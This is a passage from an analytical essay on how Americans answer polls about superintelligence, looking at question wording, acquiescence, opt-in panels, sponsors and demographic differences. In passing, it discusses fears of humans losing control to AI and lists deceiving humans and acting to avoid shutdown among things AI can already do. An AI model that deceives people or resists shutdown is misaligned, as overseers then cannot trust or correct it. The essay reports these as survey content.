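Teslo concluded that Americans reject "AI gone right" as well as AI gone wrong, at least in its effects on society and the economy. Much safety research aims to prevent human extinction, but a world in which everyone survives isn't necessarily a good one. Teslo noted that Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI do what people intend, has put the chance of extinction above 10%. If most people would dislike the outcome even when alignment succeeds, the companies are asking them to risk extinction for something they don't want.

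At a 10% chance of disaster, a person with Ann's values gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so even someone who loves the prize should narrowly decline. Carol would get 0.9 × (−20) − 100 = −118. Removing the danger would raise her result to −20, which is still negative.

Teslo attributes the rejection to people's sense that they would lose power. Governments and employers now need ordinary people to run banks, sit on juries and keep the water clean. This gives people bargaining power, because they can strike, resign or refuse to cooperate. If machines did all of this work better, nobody would have to bargain with ordinary people, who would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Teslo calls this process "gradual disempowerment", a term borrowed from researchers. It could happen without an AI rebellion or a dramatic moment at which humans lose.

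This is a good reason to dislike such a world, but the survey results are weak evidence that most people share it, because Teslo reported what share of people rejected each future, not why. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economy they want from AI, does include reasons. People who wanted to keep jobs mostly talked about identity, purpose and social connection. A few came closer to Teslo's concern, including one who hoped to "have my destiny in my own hands", but that person also worried about people becoming addicted to games.

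Teslo was not certain that mass unemployment would happen, and she expected political opposition and physical bottlenecks to slow full automation. She was also unsure of the remedy. If developing AI at the current speed leads to the unwelcome future, she saw a case for pausing until people have a clearer idea of how to proceed. If that future can be avoided, the results are an objection to one plan for superintelligence rather than to superintelligence itself.

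### Lost work

A person who rejects a world without work has not necessarily rejected superintelligence, because unemployment is not part of the definition. A country could have a superintelligent machine and still reserve some jobs for people, or use the machine only for science.

Americans also valued work for reasons unrelated to AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Americans still believe in work* reports that in April 2026, 75% of more than 2,000 adults favoured requiring people without disabilities to work or look for work to receive welfare, and 22% were opposed. Some of the 65% in the Blue Rose survey were presumably expressing the same attitude. A minority disagrees, concentrated among younger voters and Democrats. One respondent in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* wanted to "decouple income from labor" and to count care, art and volunteering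 as work.

Teslo's strong reply is that the people building AI themselves link superintelligence to mass unemployment. She cited an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, said that AI would leave nearly every human permanently unemployable and reliant on government welfare. If Lin is right, superintelligence would not leave plenty of jobs, so it is reasonable to ask people about the two together.

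The Collective Intelligence Project's survey comes closest to separating people's views of AI's capability from their views of the life that would come with it. It described two societies in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everybody has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everybody has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. Respondents preferred the society with guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%, and Time's *People want jobs not UBI* (2026) reports that 9% had no preference. AI was equally capable in both societies, so the preference must be about how people would live.

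That is evidence for the objection that asking about "a world without work" measures attitudes to work. It doesn't show that the 52% wanted AI to handle most tasks, since AI did so in both societies. The sample is also far from representative of humanity. The project recruited people online through Prolific, a panel for paid research, and 67% of them were under 35. In North America, jobs led by only 47% to 41%, which could easily be chance because the group must have been fairly small.

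A guaranteed job might not give people everything they value in a job, either. It could provide company, a routine and perhaps a purpose, the benefits that people who chose one mentioned. But if a machine could do the same work better, a strike wouldn't trouble anyone much, so these workers would lose the bargaining power that Teslo wants to protect.

### Whether people accept the assumption

All of these questions require people to suppose that something has gone well. Some people won't suppose it, often without realising. Gina Neff, who directs a centre on technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, told Time that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in the AI economy giving them "a good and stable income". If she is right, a person who reads "guaranteed income" may picture a small payment that the next government cuts.

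In March, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that 56% of 2,716 people distrusted the statement by leaders in government and technology that AI will create prosperity for everyone, while 36% trusted it. Among a larger sample that month, 54% thought the government's priority for people who lose work to AI should be creating well-paid jobs, and 17% preferred giving them money directly.

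The 65% who reject a world without work may therefore include many people like Bill, who would enjoy a secure life of leisure but don't believe they would get one. Others, like Carol, would reject it even if their income were secure. The difference matters for policy because a credible guarantee, such as the equal ownership that many of Blue Rose's 12,000 respondents favoured, could win over people like Bill. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking everyone who rejects the scenario, "Would you still reject it if you were certain that your income would never fall?" Some respondents might not believe that either, but the answers would at least show how many people still object.

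### Lost control

The phrase "a world run by superintelligent AI" has the same problem as "a world without work". It describes one possible arrangement, close to Tegmark's benevolent dictator, and people can reject it while wanting a superintelligence that answers to humans. In the November survey, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% said that no superintelligent agents should exist. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% rejected such a world without saying that no superintelligent agents should exist. The 68% who wanted humans to make all major decisions could also, in principle, have a superintelligence to advise them.

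That arrangement might not last. A leader who ignores an adviser that is nearly always right will usually do worse than one who follows it, and after a few years of competition humans might be making the decisions in name only. Someone who expects this has a reason to treat superintelligence and loss of control as inseparable, just as Lin treats superintelligence and unemployment. But this is a prediction, and a respondent who doesn't share it has no reason to reject superintelligence just because they reject loss of control.

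The Collective Intelligence Project's result seems to contradict Blue Rose's. Of its respondents, 38% agreed and 28% disagreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives. The two surveys had very different samples, but they also asked different questions. Someone can believe that AI would decide better and still not want it to decide, just as a woman can accept that her sister would choose a more suitable husband for her and still prefer to choose for herself. The comparison with governments also matters. Since 56% of the project's respondents distrusted their own government to do what is right, many could expect AI to make better decisions without thinking highly of AI.

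### Missing benefits

Teslo was right to limit her conclusion to society and the economy. The futures in her summary include unemployment and machine rule, but not medical cures or the scientific advances that made people optimistic in the CBS News poll. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 43% put health care among their top three priorities for the future, ahead of meaningful work at 35%.

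Leaving a benefit out of a question can reverse the answer. Suppose someone values losing paid work at −60, losing control at −40 and curing most diseases at +120. Asked only about the two losses, they would reject a future worth −100. Adding the cures raises the total to +20, so they would accept it. They would still prefer a future with the cures and neither loss, which is worth +120. This example assumes that the values can be added together. Some people would not give up self-government for any medical benefit, so the cures would not change their answer.

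A factorial experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a scenario independently, could measure this. Each respondent would read one of eight versions of the future, covering every combination of work kept or lost, humans or AI in charge, and cures mentioned or not. With 2,000 respondents, 250 would read each version. Researchers could then measure the effect of losing work by comparing the 1,000 people whose version kept it with the 1,000 whose version didn't, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The other features would be equally common in both groups, so they could not explain the difference. The experiment would cost little more than the November survey did, and would show whether people object mainly to superintelligence itself or to what might come with it, such as losing work or having AI in charge.

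### Imagining another life

Even with a complete description, people would be judging a life that nobody has led, and they tend to fill the gaps from their own experience. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, people in financial difficulty generally preferred guaranteed jobs, but those who were also dissatisfied with their present job split about evenly. Their dissatisfaction apparently affected their answers, even though the guaranteed jobs were supposed to have better conditions than existing ones. Only 27% of respondents said that their own job met their standard for a good one, although 67% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world.

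Many also thought other people would turn to drink, drugs and violence, or become bored, in a society with a guaranteed income. One respondent expected many people to just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep. Among people aged 56 to 65, 79% agreed, compared with 19% of Buddhists. The two groups can't both be right about human nature, and whether a person rejects a workless world may depend on which group's view they share.

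Life without paid work is not completely unfamiliar, however, because millions of retired Americans live on an income that doesn't depend on a job. If people rejected such a life only because they couldn't imagine it, older Americans should be the keenest on it, but in the survey of 12,000 people, younger respondents were keener. The comparison is imperfect, because a pension after forty years of work feels earned, and retired people are still needed by somebody and live in a society where others work. Older respondents may also have been thinking of their grandchildren.

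## How definitions, answer options and samples change the figures

People who can't easily picture a future with superintelligence have to rely on the pollster's description of it and pick from the answers offered. Both can change the results a lot. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 9% of Americans said AI would do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm than good. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in April, 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm.

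Public opinion is very unlikely to have reversed in three months. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities let respondents choose from more levels of good and harm, and only 19% expected an even balance, compared with 46% of Monmouth's respondents. Monmouth interviewed people by telephone, while Rethink Priorities recruited them online. Because the polls differed in description, answer options and sample, nobody can tell from these two polls how much each difference mattered.

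### The description of the machine

Bryson Gillette has polled Americans using both short and long descriptions of superintelligence. In September 2026, as Mousicos reported, voters read a one-line definition, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligence. The 2025 description was much longer. It covered the companies' plans and the claims of supporters and critics, and it listed six feats, including coordinating global shipping and solving philosophical problems that people have struggled with for centuries. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, respondents had also rated 13 possible benefits and 12 risks of advanced AI before they said whether anyone should develop superintelligence.

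After the long description, 64% opposed building superintelligence at the time, only 6 points more than after the one-line definition. This doesn't prove that the long description had little effect, because the answer options and the population also differed, and a questionnaire that mentions both the end of disease and the end of humanity could push people in either direction.

Other pollsters don't define their terms. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median respondent in the 2023 supplement expected both human-level AI and superintelligence in five years, but the survey defined neither term. Many respondents probably didn't distinguish between the two. A pollster could measure how much the wording matters by asking a random half of a sample about "superintelligence" and the other half about "AI smarter than humans", but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

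Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested another change of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They randomly assigned Americans to read different texts about AI and questioned them before and after. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read texts of this kind, the evidence favoured no effect of the human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

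A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became worse, and they became less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a change than no change, of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people changed their views about humans losing control of AI, even though the articles had warned of that kind of danger.

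A text's claims therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses words like "think". This fits Rethink Priorities' suspicion about the Monmouth poll, since "think for themselves" suggests a machine with its own purposes, which is a claim about what AI is. But a poll's description is much shorter than the articles in the experiment, and many respondents may skim it. Even in the experiment, where people were paid $16.50 to read, 85 of 900 failed a reading test, and Hou and colleagues excluded them.

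Adding a condition about the machine to the question can change the figures even more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a split-ballot experiment in which people imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. About 42% of the public supported the project when the question didn't mention safeguards, compared with about 21% when people were told there were none and about 48% when they were told there were some.

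The 42% is much closer to the 48% than to the 21%, so most respondents apparently assumed that a responsible company would have safeguards. The experiment was about a conscious machine, and people may be less trusting about a superintelligent one. Still, if a question about superintelligence doesn't mention safeguards, each respondent has to decide whether there are any, and adding one sentence about them could change the result by 20 points or more.

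### The answers on offer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that used random samples. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one. In Pew's survey, for example, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

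The table shows three of Roser's five surveys and two that used opt-in panels. The last column leaves out everyone who chose a middle answer or had no view.

| Survey in 2026 | Negative answer | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |
| AI Policy Institute, June (opt-in) | More concerned than excited | 56% | 19% | 18% | 76% |
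| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm than good | 55% | None reported | 34% | 62% |
| Blue Rose Research, March (opt-in) | Pessimistic about AI's development | 41% | None reported | 44% | 48% |

Pew and Quinnipiac found nearly the same share of negative answers, but Quinnipiac's share of positive answers was 25 points higher. Many people in Pew's middle group may lean towards AI when they have to choose. But the polls also asked different questions, Pew about concern and excitement and Quinnipiac about good and harm. A patient can be more concerned than excited about an operation and still expect it to do more good than harm.

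Roser's title is slightly too strong, because negative answers did not outnumber positive ones on the Blue Rose question. Roser excluded opt-in panels on purpose, so the omission is not an error in the comparison. The word "optimistic" may also attract people who are cheerful about most things. All these questions concern AI in general, but 69% of respondents in the Blue Rose survey expected AI more intelligent than humans to be harmful.

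A middle answer had a large effect on questions about pace as well. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) includes two polls from 2023. In March, Public First let people say that AI development should continue at about the same pace. That answer got 39%, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. In July, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov offered no middle answer, and 72% chose to slow down, against 12% for going faster. Four months of news about AI may explain part of the jump from 33% to 72%, but the missing middle answer probably explains more.

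Numerical answers are even easier to influence. When Public First asked for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, the median answer was 1%. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15%. Public First offered six options, and 1% was the third lowest, close to the middle of the list. People with no idea of the probability may take the middle of a list as a sensible answer. If most of the options had been above 10%, the median would surely have been higher.

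Figures also depend on whether a poll asks about concern or likelihood. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and Roser took this to mean that they believe there is a risk. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that only 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire. Rethink Priorities had raised the same objection to a YouGov question in 2023, noting that "concerned" could mean that people think extinction is probable, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

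The order of the answers can also affect a result. People who read a list tend to favour the options near the top, while people who hear one over the telephone tend to favour the last ones. Pollsters can deal with this fairly easily by reversing the list for a random half of the sample, which spreads the bias equally between both ends of the scale but does not remove it.

### Arguments for one side or both

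The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 is a good case for studying how arguments affect answers, because several pollsters asked about it within a few weeks. The table also includes two later questions about different pauses.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | A message in favour of the pause | 69% | 13% |
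| YouGov, April 2023 | Three other versions, one with an argument against | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | "Some" technology leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | A "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | "Some experts" propose a pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |

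Support for the pause was 7 to 10 points lower in Rethink Priorities' poll than in YouGov's three versions. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might be the reason. It had replaced a reference to more than 1,000 signatories with "some" and added the opposing view. But adding the opposing view can't explain the whole gap, because YouGov's own version with an argument against the pause got 60% support and 21% opposition, about the same as its versions without one. Anthis and colleagues also found only a 3-point drop when they presented the critics' case. The number of signatories, the answer options or the sample may have mattered more. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 20% chose a neutral answer and 4% didn't know.

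The last question in the table, from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, was about systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. It mentioned experts on only one side, which probably raised support. Its condition was also easy to meet, because a government can pass stronger regulations long before anyone proves that such systems are safe.

More Americans supported a pause than opposed it in every version, but the lead ranged from 24 to 56 points. Two reports could therefore both be right that Americans favoured a pause but quote very different majorities.

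### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Some respondents agree with a statement whatever it says, a tendency that researchers call acquiescence. Pollsters can measure it by asking about a statement and its opposite. Suppose 64% agree with a statement and 50% agree with its opposite, and assume that everyone either has a real view or agrees with both. The two figures add up to 114% because people who agree with both are counted twice, so those people make up 14% of respondents. Subtracting them from both figures leaves 50% who really support the statement and 36% who really oppose it. Among people with a real view, support is 50/86, or about 58%.

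In AIMS, 71% favoured regulation that slows AI, and 37% opposed it when the question was reversed. The same method implies that 8% agreed with anything, 63% were really in favour and 29% were really against, so support among people with a view was about 68%. If some people rejected both statements or stayed neutral, more than 8% must have agreed with both. The lead is 34 points before and after the correction, because people who agree with anything add the same amount to each side. It is therefore safer to quote than the total in favour.

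Researchers don't always fully correct for acquiescence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) combines answers on a scale from 1 to 7 into two scores. The score for slowing AI averages the answers to two statements in favour and one against, with the last answer reversed. Someone who strongly agrees with all three gets (7 + 7 + 1)/3 = 5, a point above the neutral score of 4. The score for banning advanced AI has no reversed statement, so someone who strongly agrees with every statement gets a 7 and appears to support a ban as strongly as possible.

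The AI Policy Institute's statements on human control had no reversed versions either. Among voters, 82% agreed that companies should demonstrate control first, 86% that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control. Acquiescence probably raised all three figures, but it can't account for the majorities. Only 8% disagreed that companies should demonstrate control, so for real opponents to outnumber real supporters, more than 74% of voters would have to have agreed regardless of what the statement said.

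The 2025 survey shows a related problem, because respondents rated a list of approaches to advanced AI one at a time and could support as many as they liked. The Future of Life Institute reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. About as many supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulation like that of software came third, ahead of an immediate pause at 64%. With about 73% supporting the drug model and at least 64% the software model, at least 37% must have supported both, even though drugs need approval before release and software usually doesn't.

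The list also included unrestricted development. Among people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 39% supported it. This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to nearly 6% of adults, more than the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible" when they had to choose a single position. Since the low scorers were also among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, the share of all adults who supported it must be between about 6% and 39%. If Tegmark had subtracted that share from 100%, instead of the 5%, the headline figure would have been between about 61% and 94%.

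Many of these low scorers can't have meant their support very seriously. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach among them, behind heavily regulated development. When they had to choose one position on superhuman AI, only 23% chose to let development go ahead, so at least 16% of the group supported unrestricted development on the list but did not choose it for superhuman AI. A forced choice is a better guide than the list to what people would do if they couldn't have everything, but a worse guide to what they would tolerate, because it records only their favourite.

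### Opinions made up on the spot

Respondents can also answer a question without having had a view on it beforehand. The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. So many people changed sides, in both directions, that the answers fitted a simple model in which a minority had firm views and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin.

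In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but companies are trying to build it, and most pollsters describe it to respondents. A person who has never thought about it can still apply views they already hold, such as a distrust of technology companies or a dislike of losing control. An answer formed this way isn't random, but it depends heavily on the pollster's description.

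Converse's method can help show how settled opinion on AI is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. Their ratings of AI's likely impact on the United States had a correlation of 0.64 across the two surveys. In Converse's model, if there are two equally popular answers, the correlation equals the share of people with firm views. The others answer at random, so they add nothing to the correlation. A correlation of 0.64 would then mean that about 64% had firm views.

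That calculation covers only the 1,089 people whose ratings Annenberg could compare, presumably because the others were unsure at least once. If those others had no firm view, the share falls to about 56%. This estimate is rough because Annenberg used a five-point scale, and a person can move one point along it without answering at random. But the answers were far from random. They were almost as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66, although some people's actual use changed in those months.

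Annenberg didn't ask about superintelligence, and views on that are probably less settled. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, only about half of adults had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about prohibiting superintelligence without explaining the word, 24% were unsure. A pollster could use Bishop's method and first ask, "Have you thought about this enough to have an opinion?" People who follow the news would then count for more, so the answers might be less representative, but they would show whether opposition depends on people who had never considered the question.

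People can also have a real opinion that doesn't affect anything else they do. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% listed AI among their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction from AI likely but didn't list AI. Some of the 25% may have invented an answer. Others may have been thinking of a distant future, or may believe that voting can't prevent extinction. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Still, a voter can care about AI without listing it among two top issues, for example by ranking it third, after rent and health care.

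### Two policies in one question

Common Dreams reported that a September 2026 Data for Progress poll asked about the pause and the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill together, and 68% were in favour. The result therefore doesn't show how many people supported each measure.

Suppose 30% of voters want both the pause and the ban, 38% want only the pause and 32% want neither. The package gets 68% support if everyone who wants only the pause accepts it as better than nothing, and 30% if they all reject it because of the ban. The result depends on whether that 38% would accept a compromise, which the pollster did not measure.

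Asking about each policy separately would solve this. A combined question can still be useful to members of Congress, who have to vote on a whole bill and may want to know whether the public would accept it.

### Who answers

To explain why the comparison left out opt-in panels, Roser cited an opt-in poll that suggested one in five American adults under 30 believed the Holocaust was a myth. Pew repeated the question with randomly recruited people and got 3%. Some people join opt-in panels for the money and click through the questions as quickly as they can.

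Careless respondents distort small percentages much more than large ones. Suppose 10% of a sample choose at random between yes and no. A view that nobody holds will then appear to have 5% support, while a view that 64% of the careful respondents hold will appear to have 62.6%. With five answer options instead of two, the same careless respondents would add 2 points to each. Findings such as the 5% who want superhuman AI "as quickly as possible" therefore need more caution than the large majorities do, at least when the sample comes partly from a panel.

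Pollsters have ways to reduce the problem. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed hidden attention checks. Rethink Priorities excluded such people, estimated how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education and party, and then used the true size of each group to calculate a national figure. On the question closest to Pew's, 56% of the institute's opt-in sample were more concerned than excited, similar to Pew's 52%, but 18% were more excited than concerned, twice Pew's 9%. The institute surveyed likely voters and Pew surveyed all adults, so the difference may not be due to the opt-in panel.

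A reader poll has none of these safeguards. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported 1,787 responses to a question about letting AI surpass human intelligence. Of these readers, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. The usual formula would give the 46% a margin of error of 2.3 points, but it assumes a random sample, and these readers chose to answer after reading about a threat to human survival on a science website. Their comments are more useful than the percentages because they show that some people who fear superintelligence also think it is too late to stop it.

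### Who pays

The sponsor of a poll usually chooses the questions and often decides whether to publish the answers. AI Impacts warns in its catalogue that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and might release a survey only if they like the results, and it describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocacy group that favours caution. Transformer pointed out that the Future of Life Institute released its 2025 poll alongside the statement it had organised against superintelligence.

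If true support is 50% and a sponsor pays for five identical polls of 1,000 people each, publishing only the most favourable will overstate support by about 1.8 points on average. Choosing the most favourable of five wordings could raise the figure far more, since polls in 2023 found support for a pause ranging from 49% to 69%. The wording of a published poll is therefore a greater concern than whether the sponsor withheld others.

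Sponsors don't always get the answer they might want. Rethink Priorities reported lower support for a pause than YouGov had found. The AI Policy Institute published the result in which guardrails were more popular than a ban, and wrote that voters who preferred a ban to no regulation seemed to be rejecting the lack of regulation more than calling for prohibition. Both organisations published their questions in full, so readers can judge the wording for themselves.

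### Which results hold up

Opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions is fairly robust to differences in survey design. In the 2025 survey, 64% opposed it and 16% were willing to let companies go ahead, a lead of 48 points. Across the pause polls, the lead varied by 32 points. If the 2025 survey was biased against superintelligence by that much, a neutral version would still show opponents ahead by 16 points.

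In a more extreme comparison, two polls were 49 points apart. Monmouth found a 32-point lead for "more harm", and Rethink Priorities found a 17-point lead for "more good". A difference of that size would be just enough to erase the 48-point lead. It seems unlikely here, because "AI that significantly exceeds the best humans" is a narrower term than "AI", which covers everything from spam filters to autonomous weapons. People asked about "AI" can more easily change their answer by thinking of a different example.

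A majority would also still want companies to demonstrate control after any plausible correction for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements. But the exact sizes of these majorities are unreliable, and so are comparisons that depend on a few points, such as 58% against 64% in two differently worded surveys. Support for a permanent ban is the least certain of the policy results. It was 30% when people could choose "not until it is safe" instead, and the 68% support for the bill can't be separated from support for a pause.

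Results on AI in general depend the most on the question asked. In the first seven months of 2026, the share of Americans who answered negatively, among those who took a side, ranged from 48% to 85%.

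## Who is for and against, and the reasons they give

Comparing groups within a single survey avoids part of this problem, because everyone answers the same question. Men, high earners, people who work in technology and heavy users of AI are more supportive than other Americans of machines that surpass humans. But most of the differences are modest, and people's support depends more on what they expect such a machine to do than on which of these groups they belong to.

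### Sex, income and party

In 2018, only a minority of each demographic group supported developing high-level machine intelligence, which many people would call human-level AI. In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe used multiple regression to see which traits went with support. This method estimates how much difference one trait makes between people who are alike in the other traits measured. It helps because the groups overlap. For example, more men than women have written computer programs, so simply comparing men and women would partly compare programmers with everyone else.

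Support was higher among men than women, among people with family incomes above $100,000 than those below $30,000, and among people with programming or computer science experience than those without. Republicans were more supportive than independents and people who chose "other". Zhang and Dafoe noted the result for women because some writers had claimed that mainly men worry about advanced AI, either for evolutionary reasons or because men can ignore nearer harms such as biased algorithms.

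In 2025, Bryson Gillette found similar differences between people who were "bought in" to superhuman AI and those who were "not bought in" (they said never, or not until it is safe).

| | Bought in (16% of adults) | Not bought in (64% of adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 66% male | 55% female |
| Age | 39% aged 18–34 | 45% aged 55 or over |
| Politics | 47% Republican | Ideologically similar to all adults |
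| Own rating of their AI knowledge | 36% advanced or expert | 55% none or basic |
| Use of AI tools | 42% daily | 27% never |

Two-thirds of the people who were bought in were men, but if men are 49% of adults, only about 22% of men were bought in (0.66 × 16%/0.49), compared with 11% of women. The same calculation puts the share who were not bought in at 59% of men and 69% of women. Men were twice as likely as women to be bought in, but a clear majority of them still opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions.

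*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that support for federal funding of AI research also varied by sex and income. Men were more likely than women to support it (54% to 40%), as were people with incomes of at least $200,000 compared with those below $35,000 (59% to 41%). High earners may expect to gain more from AI, for instance through shares they own, but this is a guess.

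Party predicts people's attitudes less reliably. Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in 2018, and warned against reading much into their results on party. In October 2025, the people who would let companies build superhuman AI leaned Republican, but Eom and colleagues found that more Democrats than Republicans (54% to 45%) were willing to fund AI research with federal money. Both results fit the parties' usual views of business and public spending, so they may have little to do with AI.

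Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. A Republican president who resisted slowing AI down had taken office in between, which may explain the change better than anything people had learned about AI. The parties were closer on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

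### Age and use of AI

People who supported superhuman AI were younger than average, but adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group about AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, and 11% expected a positive effect. Among people aged 65 or over, 30% expected a negative effect and 21% a positive one.

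One explanation is that "young" covers two groups. Eom and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to see AI as highly risky for society (57%), while those aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see it as highly beneficial (31%, against 24% of the younger group). Bryson Gillette's youngest group, aged 18 to 34, includes most of both. Young adults' attitudes may also have become more negative between the two surveys. In any case, a minority of young adults can be enthusiastic even if the group as a whole is pessimistic. If people aged 18 to 34 are about 29% of adults, only about 22% of them were bought in.

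In a second regression, Zhang and Dafoe compared people who supported AI in general to the same degree. Among them, those aged 73 or over were more supportive of high-level machine intelligence, and those with a four-year college degree were less supportive. Graduates may have distinguished more sharply between today's AI and a machine that could do their own jobs, but Zhang and Dafoe did not explain the result.

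People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected it to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. But another 29% of heavy users expected a negative effect. The survey doesn't show whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who already like it use it more. Frequent use doesn't seem to remove worry, since Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all Americans.

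Demographic traits explain little of the variation in concern about AI. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems. In a regression, twelve traits, including age, education, income and politics, accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's average concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, and no other trait had a noticeable effect.

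Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 problems, well behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, though people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about it on average. Spirituality was the only trait with a noticeable link to this worry, and the correlation of 0.20 means the two measures share just 4% of their variation.

### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

In 2025, Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI. Respondents read a list of abilities and said whether AI already had each one, when it would, or whether it never would. The list included things AI could already do, such as recommending films, translating accurately, deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and things it could not, such as feeling genuine emotions and running a successful company. The firm then grouped people by how many of 16 answers they got right.

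| Score | Share of sample | Not bought in to superhuman AI | Ambiguous | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16) | 24% | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 49% | 20% | 23% |

On this evidence, people who know more about AI are more opposed to building a superhuman version, but people who say they know a lot tend to be less opposed. People who said they knew a lot made up 36% of those who were bought in. When respondents rated policies one at a time, 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning, 39% of daily AI users and 39% of low scorers.

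The two results are compatible if many people misjudge their own knowledge. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct, compared with 48% for everyone, though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. If "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only choices, random guessing would average 50%.

Bryson Gillette's own figures also support this. Among high scorers, 45% called their knowledge basic and 35% called it working knowledge, so at most 20% can have rated it advanced or expert. Self-described experts also made predictions like those of low scorers. Of these experts, 36% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers.

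Overconfidence is a less convincing explanation of why people who work in AI support unrestricted development, since they presumably know something about the subject. They may be reluctant to oppose their own livelihood, or people who fear AI may avoid such jobs. But some of the AI workers' support is as hard to take literally as the low scorers', because the policy they favoured most was slow, heavily regulated development.

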